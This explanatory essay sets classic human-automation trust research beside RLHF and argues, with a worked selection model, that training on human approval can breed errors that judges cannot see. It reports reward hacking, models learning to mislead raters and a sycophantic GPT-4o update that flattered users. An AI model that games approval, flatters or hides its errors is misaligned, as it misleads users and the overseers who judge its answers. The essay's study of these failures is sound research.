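# Human-automation research and AI trained on human approval: which design lessons still hold

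## What is human-automation research, and how does human approval train an AI model?

Human-automation research is the study of how people work with machines that do part of a job for them. It first focused on aircraft cockpits, ships, power stations and factories, and later spread to hospitals. In their review *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See define automation as any technology that selects data, processes it, makes decisions or controls a process. This includes autopilots and software that suggests a rating for a mammogram. The person mostly supervises, letting the machine run while it does well and stepping in when it doesn't. This is hard because the machine is usually right. A pilot whose autopilot has held its course on hundreds of flights gets almost no practice at noticing when it drifts.

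Human-automation research distinguishes reliance from trust. *Reliance* is the behavior of leaving the machine in control or acting on its output. *Trust*, for Lee and See, is an attitude, the expectation that the machine will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is exposed to the consequences. Trust makes reliance more likely but doesn't guarantee it, since an operator may trust a controller and still not have time to switch it on.

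In a 1997 paper that clinical writers still draw on, Parasuraman and Riley described two ways reliance on automation can go wrong. *Misuse* means relying on it too much, and does not imply malice. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. *Disuse* means relying on automation too little. Some paper-mill operators, for example, rejected automated controllers and lost any benefit the controllers could have brought.

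Medicine has taken over the same terms. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, a 2026 article, splits the errors of overreliance into commission, where the clinician follows a wrong recommendation, and omission, where the clinician does nothing because the software raised nothing. Errors of commission can be frequent. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes, wrong suggestions cut the share of mammograms that very experienced radiologists rated correctly from 82% to 46%. (The "AI" was a simulation, so the result concerns people's response to advice they believed came from a machine.)

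*Calibrated trust* is trust that matches what the system can do. Lee and See call trust above that level overtrust and trust below it distrust. They also want trust to have *resolution*, meaning that it should change when the machine's ability changes. Someone who accepts nine in ten suggestions from a program that is right nine times in ten looks well calibrated, but if they choose which ones to reject at random, their trust lacks resolution and they catch only about a tenth of the program's errors.

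### Hits, misses and false positives

If a household smoke alarm sounds during a fire, that is a hit. If it stays silent during a fire, that is a miss, and if it sounds when there is no fire, that is a false alarm. *Smoke Alarms in U.S. Home Fires* (Ahrens, 2019) reports that from 2012 to 2016, alarms operated in 88% of reported fires that were large enough to trigger them in homes that had them. The miss rate was therefore 12%.

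False alarms do harm when people respond by ignoring or disabling the alarm. UL, an American product-safety organization, says cooking causes 73% of nuisance smoke alarms and that this is why many people disable their alarms, a clear example of disuse. Parasuraman and Riley attribute much disuse to false alarms, and the false alarms to designers who neglect the base rate, which is how often the dangerous condition occurs. Suppose a factory sensor makes 10,000 checks, 10 of which coincide with a real fault. If it catches 9 of those faults and sounds falsely on 1% of the other checks, it produces 9 true alarms and about 100 false ones. An operator who responds to every alarm would then find no fault about 11 times out of 12, even though the sensor's detection and false-alarm rates look good on paper.

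Someone who checks an AI model's answers is in effect an alarm for errors. The person or model that decides whether an output is acceptable is usually called the *judge*. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) defines the judge's *false positive rate* as the share of wrong outputs that the judge accepts as right. This term can confuse readers used to alarms, because a judge's "positive" is a verdict of "correct" rather than a warning. A judge's false positive therefore corresponds to a smoke alarm missing a fire, not to a false alarm. If 20 answers in 100 are wrong and the judge approves 6 of those 20, the false positive rate is 30%, regardless of the verdicts on the other 80.

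A *visible error* is one a given judge usually catches, and a *hidden error* is one the same judge usually approves. The same bug can be visible to a senior programmer and hidden from a student.

### How RLHF works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, turns human judgments into a training signal. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used it to train GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to continue stories in a chosen style and summarize articles. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to turn the larger GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe recognizably the same pipeline for statisticians.

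RLHF starts from a model that can already write. The model first learns to predict the next word or word fragment through pretraining on large amounts of text, then learns to imitate good answers that people wrote through supervised fine-tuning. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for fine-tuning and hired about 40 contractors, most of whose work went into the later stages.

The developers then collect ratings. The model produces several answers to one prompt, and a person says which is better. Comparing answers is easier than writing an ideal one or scoring each one. Ziegler and colleagues found that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank four to nine answers, and a ranking of nine gives 36 pairwise comparisons. Contractors agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. These ratings or choices become the *approval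 signal* when training uses them as a reward.

Next comes the *reward model*, a second model that learns to predict the ratings. It gives each answer a single number $r$, and the standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, ties those numbers to people's choices:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, people are expected to prefer each one half the time. If answer A scores one point higher, people are expected to prefer it about 73% of the time, and if it scores two points higher, about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only differences between scores matter, so a score of zero has no special meaning, and no score marks the line between acceptable and unacceptable answers. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by the contractors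 whose judgments they were trained on, and 69.6% of choices by other contractors. The contractors agreed with each other at a similar rate.

Finally the developers train the language model to score well. It writes an answer, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. No person needs to read these answers. The 31,000 prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used at this stage carried no human labels at all. Because the reward model is reliable only for text like the text it learned from, the objective includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

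$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $\pi$ the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the starting model. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the two models' probabilities have moved apart, and $\tau$ sets the price of moving. Liu and colleagues give the exact solution:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\tau}$$

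Ideal training multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that depends on its score. With $\tau = 1$, an answer that scores one point higher than another becomes 2.7 times as likely relative to it as before. With $\tau = 0.5$, it becomes 7.4 times as likely. A lower $\tau$ therefore means more *optimization pressure*, a stronger push towards high-scoring answers. The formula does not include truth, so a wrong answer and a right one with the same score have their probabilities multiplied by the same factor.

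Developers often repeat this loop, collecting fresh comparisons on the newly trained model's answers and refitting the reward model. In Ziegler and colleagues' work on summarizing Reddit posts, people preferred the model trained this way to one trained on a single early batch of ratings 71% of the time. Some newer methods, the best known being direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and adjust the language model straight from the comparisons. Liu and colleagues show that direct preference optimization still assumes the same link between scores and choices. The scores are implicit in the language model's probabilities.

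### Correctness, approval and the proxy

Wen and colleagues distinguish three quantities that are easy to confuse when people talk about a model "getting better". Correctness is what the developers want. Human approval is what a person with limited time says about the output. The third quantity is the proxy for approval that training actually maximizes, usually the reward model's score.

Their programming task makes all three concrete. A program counted as correct if it passed every test for its problem, an average of 34 tests. Approval was the verdict of a student programmer who had ten minutes to inspect and run the program. To design the training proxy, the researchers watched how such programmers check code and found that they mostly wrote a couple of simple tests, so the proxy rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests in the set. The proxy correlated with the students' verdicts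 at 0.59, nearly as well as one student's verdicts correlated with another's (0.63). True correctness correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49, so passing the two simplest tests predicted human approval better than being correct did.

There are two gaps here, with different remedies. One is between the proxy and approval. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) is the classic study of it. Its experiments replaced the human raters with a fixed "gold" reward model, so that the researchers could keep measuring the gold score while they trained a model against a proxy fitted to the gold model's choices. According to the summary in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold score first rose as the trained model moved away from its starting point, then fell. Overoptimization is the later stage, when the proxy score rises while the real target falls. It is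 an extreme case of *reward hacking*, which means scoring higher on the training signal without doing better at the intended task. More ratings and a better reward model can narrow this gap.

They do not narrow the gap between what raters approve and what is correct. Even a perfect reward model would reproduce the raters' mistakes. Ziegler and colleagues warned of this danger in 2019. Their summarizing models copied whole sentences from the article, and people preferred the results even to summaries written by humans. One explanation they offer is that some raters checked for copying as a quick way to be sure a summary was accurate. Ziegler and colleagues called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same group of people whose ratings had trained it, since success shows only that the model fits those ratings.

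Instructions to raters can also widen the gap. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to prioritize helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness when these aims conflicted in the training data, and reversed that priority only for the final evaluation.

### Who or what gives the verdict

Paid annotators are the source closest to the textbook description. They work from long written instructions, often after a screening test. They usually did not write the prompt, so they have to guess what its author wanted. They remain in use. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports in its July 2026 documentation for Claude Opus 5 that it uses crowd workers for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Lambert cautions in the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the answer an annotator prefers is only better than the alternatives shown, and that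 every answer on the screen may be wrong.

Ordinary users give feedback differently, by clicking a thumb up or down or choosing between two answers side by side. They know what they wanted, but they often don't know whether the answer is right, which may be why they asked, and nobody has told them to put accuracy ahead of a pleasant tone. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that included, among other changes, an extra reward based on users' thumbs. The new version flattered people and validated their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. The company's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding such behavior in check. Small-scale trials had not revealed the problem because the users in them liked the model.

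Automatically checked rewards don't depend on a person's opinion of each answer. A program compares a mathematical answer with the known solution, runs code against tests, or confirms that every sentence of a poem starts with the letter g. The reward matches correctness when the check covers the whole task. A check that covers only part of it can still reward wrong answers, as could the two easy tests in Wen and colleagues' experiment, which were an automatic check.

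An AI judge is a model that gives the preference verdict in place of a person, whereas an ordinary reward model predicts what people would say. AI judges are cheap and don't get tired, but like human judges, they have a false positive rate.

Developers mix these sources. OpenAI describes training on many reward signals at once, with weights that shape the final behavior. Lambert writes that nobody outside the companies knows the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models. So it is unclear how much human approval shapes any current system's behavior, though it probably matters more for open-ended advice than for mathematics.

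If a smoke alarm misses one fire in eight, those misses don't depend on which fires the people in the house would fail to smell. With RLHF, human judgments shape the model, so the judges' blind spots do too. Wen and colleagues report that their models' wrong answers became more convincing as a result. Decades of human-automation research recommend showing supervisors how confident the machine is, explaining its outputs, letting them learn from experience when it fails, and making them think before they accept an output. Does that advice still hold when the supervisor's judgments also shape the machine?

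## Where do the classic findings assume that errors ignore the judge?

In the classic experiments, the assumption is in the method section, where the researchers describe how they made the machine fail. They chose the failures in advance, so nothing a participant noticed or overlooked could change them. More generally, the *non-adversarial assumption* is that a machine's errors do not depend on what its judge can notice. This is close to true of a smoke alarm or a fuel gauge, so researchers who studied such machines had little reason to state it.

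Five narrower assumptions go with it, and a piece of work can rely on one without needing the others:

- Errors follow a schedule that is independent of the judge.
- People can learn a machine's reliability from experience.
- Human and machine make different enough mistakes that combining them helps.
- A display reports the machine's state, and viewers' reactions have not shaped it.
- The machine and its operator share a goal.

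### Failures on a schedule

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) gave the first experimental evidence that people monitor a machine worse when it behaves consistently. Forty participants flew a simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They did a manual tracking task (a stand-in for steering), managed the fuel, and supervised an automated routine that monitored the system for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, and the participants had to catch those themselves.

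The researchers set how many malfunctions the automated routine missed. According to Prinzel (2002), *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction*, the routine dealt with a constant 56.25% of malfunctions (9 in 16) for one group and a constant 87.5% (14 in 16) for another. For a third group, it switched between the two levels every ten minutes.

After about 20 minutes, participants using a routine with constant reliability were detecting substantially fewer of its failures than participants using one with variable reliability. According to Prinzel, people did equally poorly at both constant levels, and a 1997 replication dropped the low one for that reason. The variable routine's reliability averaged about 72%, between the two constant levels, so the poor detection seems to have come from reliability being constant rather than from its level. When system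 monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently with either kind of routine.

That last result helps to explain an earlier null finding. In 1989, Thackray and Touchstone gave people a simulated air traffic control task with an aid that failed twice in two hours, once early and once late. Participants responded slowly to the first failure and faster to the second, which does not suggest complacency. Parasuraman and colleagues thought the session had been too short and the participants not busy enough.

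Individual differences were large and, surprisingly, people who scored higher on complacency caught more failures. Lee and See cite a related 1993 study in which high scorers on a complacency scale detected only 53.4% of the failures of a constant routine, while low scorers detected 18.7%.

The pattern of failures affected how well participants watched, but their watching had no effect on the failures. If the routine had instead recorded which malfunctions each participant overlooked and gradually shifted its own misses towards those, its reliability could have stayed at 87.5% while the participant's detection rate fell towards zero.

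Researchers have to hold the failures fixed to measure how well people watch, so this isn't a fault in the experiment. The main finding, that busy people stop checking a machine that behaves steadily, doesn't depend on the assumption because it is about people. The assumption matters when someone uses detection rates from a simulator to estimate how many errors will get past the operator of a different machine. That estimate is reasonable only if the new machine's failures are about as easy to notice as the ones the experimenters scheduled.

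### Reliability as one number that people can learn

Research on alarms often describes a machine by a single number. The field's best-known result is a break-even point of about 70% reliability, below which an aid that diagnoses problems is more likely to harm performance than to improve it. Wickens and Dixon estimated this in 2007 by pooling earlier experiments. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues explain that method and try to improve on it in *Separation Management*, a 2012 technical note for the US Federal Aviation Administration.

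Reliability in this work is the share of all events that the aid gets right:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{H + CR}{H + CR + M + FA}$$

$H$ stands for hits, $M$ for misses, $FA$ for false alarms and $CR$ for correct rejections, the times when the aid stays silent and nothing is wrong. By Rein and colleagues' count, Wickens and Dixon found 16 usable studies, including the 1993 experiment on complacency, with 35 comparisons between people with an imperfect aid and people with none. A comparison scored 1 if the aid significantly improved performance, −1 if it significantly worsened it and 0 if there was no significant difference. A few scored 2 or −2 where a study had tested several levels of reliability. Wickens and Dixon then fitted a straight line to the scores. It crossed zero at a reliability of 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

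Rein and colleagues used effect sizes instead of scores and dropped studies, including the one from 1993, that had no proper comparison without automation. Their line crossed zero at 65% reliability, the point where automation neither helps nor harms. The interval around that estimate ran from 39% to 72%, and reliability accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in how much an aid helped. Only two of their 12 studies showed any harm from automation, and both came from the same research group and used similar tasks. Without those two, there would have been no crossing point. The 70% figure is therefore a rough guide even for the machines it describes.

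One problem is that a single reliability figure doesn't show which errors an aid makes. In one of the studies that Rein and colleagues pooled, two aids were each 60% reliable. One caught every problem but raised a false alarm on 80% of the harmless events, and it cut performance by more than two standard deviations. The other never raised a false alarm but caught only 20% of the problems. Its effect ranged from a loss of one standard deviation to a gain of about a third of one, depending on the measure.

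Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, deliberately varied the mix of errors. Student pilots did a tracking task while a small traffic display warned them of possible collisions. In the first experiment, 46 of 80 aircraft were real conflicts, and the alarm missed 10 of them and gave 10 false alarms, so it was right 75% of the time. In the second, it was also right 75% of the time, but with 4 misses and 16 false alarms. The pilots acted less readily on the alarm in the second experiment, yet their accuracy and tracking improved.

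Alarm researchers therefore knew that two machines with the same reliability can be very different to work with. Wickens and Colcombe also cite evidence that people's dependence on a machine changes with how obvious its errors are. In this literature, however, how obvious an error is does not depend on how the machine was judged in the past. Suppose two AI models are each right 90 times in 100, and the judge catches all ten of one model's errors and none of the other's. The formula gives both a reliability of 90%.

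The break-even point also applies only where people can see all the raw data that the aid uses, because Wickens and Dixon included only studies that met this condition. A pilot who doubted the collision alarm could look at the aircraft on the display, but someone who asks a model about an unfamiliar area of law has nothing comparable to check.

They also required that people had encountered the aid's errors in training, or at least knew that it was imperfect. This assumes that people learn how far to trust a machine by working with it. Prinzel traces this idea to Muir, who described trust as an expectation that changes predictably with experience. Trust grows while the machine behaves predictably, drops after a malfunction, and recovers if no more follow. Lee and See call this kind of evidence *performance*, meaning what the machine does and has done. Their review names two other bases of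 trust, *process* (how the machine works) and *purpose* (why its designers built it).

But operators can learn only from the failures they find out about. In the earlier example, a judge sees 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and approves 6 of the wrong ones. If the judge also approves all 80 right answers and the 6 errors never come to light, the model will seem to be right 86% of the time instead of 80%. Hidden failures distort an operator's experience of any machine, but when the failures don't depend on the judge, a trainer can at least stage a typical sample of them beforehand. How much such training helps with AI models is a separate question.

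Lee and See want trust to be specific as well as calibrated. Functional specificity means trusting each part or mode of a machine according to what it can do. A pilot might trust an autopilot to hold an altitude but not to manage a descent. Temporal specificity means adjusting trust as the machine's ability changes from moment to moment. Both are reasonable aims when the boundaries depend on the machine, since someone can test each mode and write the result in a manual. With a model trained on approval, an important boundary may be between the subjects where the judge can recognize a wrong answer and those where they can't. People are poorly placed to identify that boundary for themselves, and a general manual can't specify it because it varies from person to person.

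### Two detectors that miss different things

Wickens and Colcombe describe the pilot and the alarm as acting "in parallel", two detectors monitoring the same traffic, so each can catch conflicts the other misses. Suppose each alone misses 20% of conflicts. If their misses are independent, both miss only 4% of conflicts ($0.2 \times 0.2$). If the alarm misses exactly the conflicts that the pilot misses, together they still miss 20%, and the alarm adds nothing.

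People tend to use even a good aid badly. McCarley (2020) had participants detect signals with and without an aid that gave a verdict and a confidence rating on each trial. He compared the results with models of how two detectors might pool their information, ranging from perfectly efficient to highly inefficient. The aid's sensitivity ($d'$) was 3, compared with 1.33 for Wickens and Colcombe's alarm. An unbiased detector with a $d'$ of 3 is right about 93% of the time. Yet the teams of person and aid performed close to the least efficient models, and pooled their information much less well than pairs of people did. McCarley attributes this to disuse, meaning that people gave the aid too little weight.

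The person's errors and the machine's were never fully independent, because some cases are hard for both. In Wickens and Colcombe's experiment, an aircraft passing at 3 miles counted as a conflict and one passing at 4 miles did not, and these close cases were difficult for both the pilot and the alarm to classify. Chiou and Lee, in a 2021 review of trust in automation, conclude that calibrating trust makes no difference when the performance of the person and that of the machine are highly correlated. This is because it doesn't matter which one has the final say if both fail on the same cases.

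The correlated errors covered in the literature come from the task. A distant aircraft is hard for anyone to judge, and a second pilot with better eyesight or a better radar would remove the correlation. Training on approval can also produce correlated errors, because the judge's verdicts help determine which kinds of error the model keeps making. Better equipment for the machine would not fix this and might make it worse.

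### What the display reports

Much design advice is to make the machine show more of its state. Wickens and Colcombe tested one version, an alarm with a middle level for uncertain cases. The border of the display turned red for a conflict and amber for an aircraft that would pass at 3 or 4 miles. In the spoken version, a voice said "conflict" for the first and "traffic" for the second. In the first experiment, the middle level sped up responses when the tracking task was easy and slowed them down when it was hard. Over the two experiments, it had no overall benefit.

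The rule that turned the border amber used only the distance between two aircraft. Pilots may have found the color soothing or annoying, but their reactions could not affect when it appeared.

The same holds for older and less formal displays. Lee and See quote a plant operator from Zuboff's fieldwork who missed the sounds of the boiler after computers arrived. The operator used to look at the fire and "tell by its color how it was burning". The color was informative because heat and fuel caused it. If the boiler had somehow been rewarded each time the operator was satisfied, the fire would have kept its healthy color after the boiler began to fail.

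Lee and See recommend giving operators information about purpose, process and performance, in a form that suits the way people think. They expect people to trust automation whose algorithms are understandable and "seem capable" of reaching their goals. They also cite work in which dominant users preferred software that wrote "You should definitely do this", while submissive users preferred "Perhaps you should do this", and they warn that building a kind of etiquette into software may mislead people about what it can do. Approval training has a similar problem, but in Lee and See's account a designer picks the wording and can be asked to change it. In RLHF, raters compare texts that include the answer's tone, stated confidence and reasons, so they rate the decision and its presentation together.

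### A shared goal

Lee and See define trust as the expectation that an agent will help achieve a person's goals. *Purpose* is the basis of trust that directly concerns those goals. Between people, it includes loyalty, benevolence and whether the other party has "a motive to lie", a phrase Lee and See take from a 1953 book on persuasion. Their 2004 account therefore included the possibility of a deceptive partner.

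They did not carry it over to machines. Automation, they write, "lacks intentionality", though it embodies the intentions of its designers. Operators who know those intentions will therefore tend to trust a machine to work as designed. That is sensible for an autopilot, but the developers of a model trained on approval may sincerely intend correct answers while the training rewards approved ones. A user who reads an accurate statement of the company's intentions still doesn't know how far the training has departed from them.

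Lee and See come closest to stating the non-adversarial assumption when they contrast trust between people with trust in machines. Trust between people is part of an exchange in which each side knows it is being watched and may behave in a trustworthy way to get a favorable response. Lee and See write that there is "no such symmetry" between people and machines.

They support this with an experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000), in which participants ran a simulated pasteurization plant and could hand over control of a pump. Some knew they were handing it to an automatic controller, while others thought they were handing it to another operator, though the same controller ran the pump in both cases. Participants who believed they had a human partner delegated more when they thought others saw them as untrustworthy. Those who knew they had a machine showed no such pattern, which suggests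 that people don't expect a machine to care what they are like.

The experiment's findings about what people believe may well still be true. The claim about machines is harder to defend, because a judge's reactions can influence a model's later behavior even if the model is unaware of the judge. A reward computed from those reactions is enough. RLHF restores half of the symmetry, in that perception affects behavior, but not the mutual understanding that makes people wary of a charming salesman.

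The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) observes that most of the literature on trust in teams, AI and automation "assumes a shared goal", and its committee thinks any such assumption should be examined. The committee was writing about military operations, where an AI system may act on a broader view of the situation than the soldier beside it has. It worried that people would then distrust a system that was performing well. Approval training raises the opposite worry, that people will trust a system that is performing badly.

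The committee draws heavily on Chiou and Lee's 2021 review, which offers a way to study conflicting goals. To identify which situations call for negotiation, Chiou and Lee borrow a two-by-two table from social psychology that shows the choices open to a person and a machine and the outcomes for each. Where both do best from the same combination of choices, they need only *coordination*, which is a matter of timing and arrangement. Where one does better at the other's expense, they need *cooperation*, and one of them has to give something up.

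Negotiation helps when both parties can see the conflict, but in RLHF they usually can't. In most cases the correct answer also wins approval, so the table would show no conflict. The goals diverge only when an answer is wrong and the judge can't tell, and then the judge has no reason to negotiate.

Chiou and Lee also want designers to aim for *responsivity*, the degree to which automation adapts effectively to the person and the situation. That is good advice for a machine that keeps interrupting a busy pilot. Approval training is also a very powerful way of adapting a machine to people, but when raters can't check an answer, their ratings are weak evidence that the machine has adapted effectively, as responsivity requires.

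Chiou and Jessica Lee, in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, argue that more capable and interactive AI challenges the older model, in which a human supervises a dependable machine on a well-defined task. Jessica Lee (2024), in *Influence of Goal Alignment on Delegation Decisions to Human and Automated Collaborators*, examines how shared goals affect what people will delegate, and notes that people often have inaccurate expectations of an automated partner.

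### Operators under attack

Some human-factors research does involve errors meant to deceive. *GPS spoofing* means broadcasting false satellite signals so that an aircraft's receiver calculates the wrong position. *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment* (2025) cites earlier findings that many pilots know little about the danger. It adds that pilots who trust their navigation system more may be less likely to suspect spoofing when something seems off. Spoofing also adds to their workload, leaving less time to work out what is wrong.

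*Safety vs. Security* (2019) put pilots in a simulated Airbus airliner and attacked its systems. After each scenario, the pilots rated how confident they were in their response, how much work the attack had added and how it had affected their trust in the systems. They also said whether they would trust the affected system later in the same flight. According to the 2025 spoofing study, other experiments of this kind found that participants trusted a system less after a simulated attack on it.

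These studies drop the assumption that errors are unrelated to what the person watching would believe, since a spoofer wants a false position that looks plausible. But their findings apply only partly to approval training. The researchers prepared the attack scenarios, so the attacks did not improve with practice against the pilots. And a fall in trust after an attack protects a pilot only if the pilot realizes that something happened, whereas a judge who approves a wrong answer usually gets no sign that it was wrong.

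Adversarial machine learning, a field of computer security, studies the deliberate attacks that the classic findings leave out. These are typically small changes to an input that make an AI model fail and that a person wouldn't notice. The field has produced a lot of research on attackers but very little on human operators. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, looked for work on human factors published from 2021 to 2025, starting from a list of 9,275 papers on adversarial machine learning kept by the security researcher Nicholas Carlini. A search for 15 keywords left 5,719 papers. They compared the abstracts with descriptions of six topics, such as trust in AI and human perception, and then checked the likely matches by hand. Only nine papers, about 0.1% of the original list, engaged with any of the topics in a meaningful way.

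The count may be too low, because the automatic steps could have discarded relevant papers before anyone read them, and a paper may contain a user study that does not appear in its abstract. Even if the method missed nine in ten relevant papers, the true share would be about 1%.

Fan and colleagues point out that most of the few studies that include people test separately whether the same altered input fools a person and a model. These studies assume that the person decides without having seen the model's answer, and that the person's feedback doesn't affect what the model does next. They therefore treat errors as a schedule of failures, even though their field is about deliberate attacks.

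Their own proposal partly removes it. They describe a self-limiting loop: an attack causes errors, users notice them and stop relying on the model, and the attack can no longer mislead them. A patient attacker can get around this by leaving the first few answers alone and attacking once users have stopped checking. In simulations, fewer attacks at well-chosen moments did more damage than frequent ones. The simulated users were mathematical models, so the result shows that the strategy can work, but not how often real people would fall for it.

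The loop in Fan and colleagues' model depends on users noticing errors. They base it on studies in which people lost confidence after a few conspicuous errors, and an error that the user approves doesn't hurt the attacker. In their model, the attacker has to plan the attack and work out when the user has stopped looking. Training on approval has no attacker and needs no plan, because the judges' verdicts determine which errors it discourages.

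## What does selection by approval do to the errors that remain?

Selection can produce a disguise that nobody planned. Asian rice farmers have traditionally weeded their paddies by hand, pulling up whatever stands out. Common barnyard grass is easy to spot because it sprawls and has red stems. But a form with upright green stems that looks much like rice spread from the Yangtze region about 1,000 years ago. Washington University in St. Louis' *Hiding in plain sight* describes genomic evidence that hand weeding helped it spread. Every plant the farmers pulled up was a real weed, so weeding improved their fields, but it also bred a weed that was hard to tell from rice.

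A judge who approves some of a model's outputs and rejects others is weeding too. The simplest way to describe this is to divide the outputs into types, each with a share $s_i$ of the total and an approval rate $a_i$. Each round of selection multiplies every share by its approval rate, then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

$$s_i' = \frac{s_i\,a_i}{\sum_j s_j\,a_j}$$

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar rule from GRPO, a common training algorithm that has the model write several answers to a prompt and favors those that score above the group's average. Biologists use the same kind of equation, called replicator dynamics, to describe natural selection. In a related result, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves that repeatedly retraining a model on the outputs people pick maximizes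 expected reward, if the picks follow a reward model. So selection does produce what judges approve of, and the remaining question is which errors come with it.

### A worked example

Suppose 70% of a model's outputs are correct, 20% are visible errors and 10% are hidden errors. The judge approves 90% of the correct outputs, 20% of the visible errors and 90% of the hidden ones. These approved outputs make up 63%, 4% and 9% of all outputs, or 76% in total. Dividing each by 76% gives the shares after one round: 82.9% correct, 5.3% visible errors and 11.8% hidden errors.

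| Round | Correct | Visible errors | Hidden errors | All errors | False positive rate | True errors per caught error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70.0% | 20.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% | 43% | 1.8 |
| 1 | 82.9% | 5.3% | 11.8% | 17.1% | 68% | 3.2 |
| 2 | 86.4% | 1.2% | 12.3% | 13.6% | 84% | 6.1 |
| 3 | 87.3% | 0.3% | 12.5% | 12.7% | 88% | 8.7 |
| Limit | 87.5% | 0% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 90% | 10 |

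The model gets much better, mostly in the first two rounds. The judge's false positive rate doubles because most of the errors it could catch are gone, even though it treats each type of output exactly as before.

Suppose the judge learns the model's reliability from the errors they catch, as operators did in the classic experiments, and that a second look clears the correct outputs they wrongly rejected. At the start, they catch errors in 17% of outputs, so the model seems to be right 83% of the time when it is right 70% of the time. In the limit, they catch errors in 1.25% of outputs, so it seems to be right almost 99% of the time when the true figure is 87.5%.

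This overestimate shrinks slightly in percentage points, from 13 to about 11, but the ratio of true errors to caught errors rises from 1.8 at the start to 10 in the limit. That ratio matters to anyone who decides how carefully to check based on how often they find errors. A judge who measured the 1.8 before training and used it as a correction factor afterwards would still underestimate the error rate more than fivefold.

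### Why a few points of approval decide the outcome

If the judge instead approves 95% of hidden errors and still approves 90% of correct outputs, the first three rounds look much the same, with total error falling from 30% to 14.6%. Total error then rises, and is back near 30% after about 20 rounds. After about 36 rounds hidden errors are as common as correct outputs, and after about 72 rounds seven outputs in eight are wrong. The overall approval rate climbs throughout, from 76.5% towards 95%, so a developer who tracked only approval would think the system was steadily improving.

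The ratio of hidden errors $h$ to correct outputs $c$ explains the difference. After $n$ rounds it is

$$\frac{h_n}{c_n} = \frac{h_0}{c_0}\left(\frac{a_h}{a_c}\right)^{n}$$

The ratio of hidden errors to correct answers starts at 1 to 7. If the judge approves 95% of hidden errors and 90% of correct answers, the ratio grows by 5.6% a round and reaches 1 to 1 after 36 rounds. If the two approval rates are equal, the ratio never changes, which is why total error stops falling at 12.5%. If the judge approved only 85% of hidden errors, the ratio would halve about every 12 rounds and the errors would eventually disappear. Even then, the false positive rate (the share of errors the judge approves) would rise towards 85%, so a rising false positive rate does not by itself show that a model is getting worse.

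A judge may prefer a hidden error to a correct answer because a wrong answer doesn't have to fit the facts, so it can leave out whatever would put the judge off. In the example, the judge rejects one correct output in ten, presumably because something about it looks wrong. Perhaps the output is messy, expresses doubt, or states that what the user wants is impossible. But facts the judge can check give correct answers an advantage. Which effect is stronger probably varies by task and would be hard to measure. To reliably detect a gap between approval rates of 90% and 95%, a developer would need roughly 430 ratings each of correct answers and hidden errors, and would first have to know which answers were the hidden errors.

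Rad and colleagues summarize a judge in one number, Youden's index $J$, which is the share of correct outputs the judge approves minus the share of wrong outputs it approves. In their model, errors die out if $J$ is above zero and take over if it is below. The worked example follows the same law in each round, since total error falls in the next round exactly when $J$ is positive. But their analysis gives all wrong answers the same false positive rate. With two types of error, selection lowers $J$. In the original example, $J$ falls from 0.47 to zero. With hidden errors approved at a rate of 0.95, it starts at 0.45 and is negative by the third round. They allow for this in principle, noting that the rates may drift and that their law gives the direction of learning at each moment. A positive $J$ measured before training therefore guarantees only that the first round of training will reduce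 total error.

RLHF can match the effect of 36 rounds of selection without running them separately. Selecting $n$ times multiplies an output's share by $a^n$, and the RLHF formula multiplies its probability by $e^{r/\tau}$. If the reward $r$ is the logarithm of the approval rate $a$, the two are identical with $n = 1/\tau$, so 36 rounds correspond to a $\tau$ of about 0.028. Real reward scores come from comparisons and needn't equal that logarithm, so we can't use the correspondence to predict when a given model would cross over. It does show why optimization pressure can help at first and become harmful as it increases.

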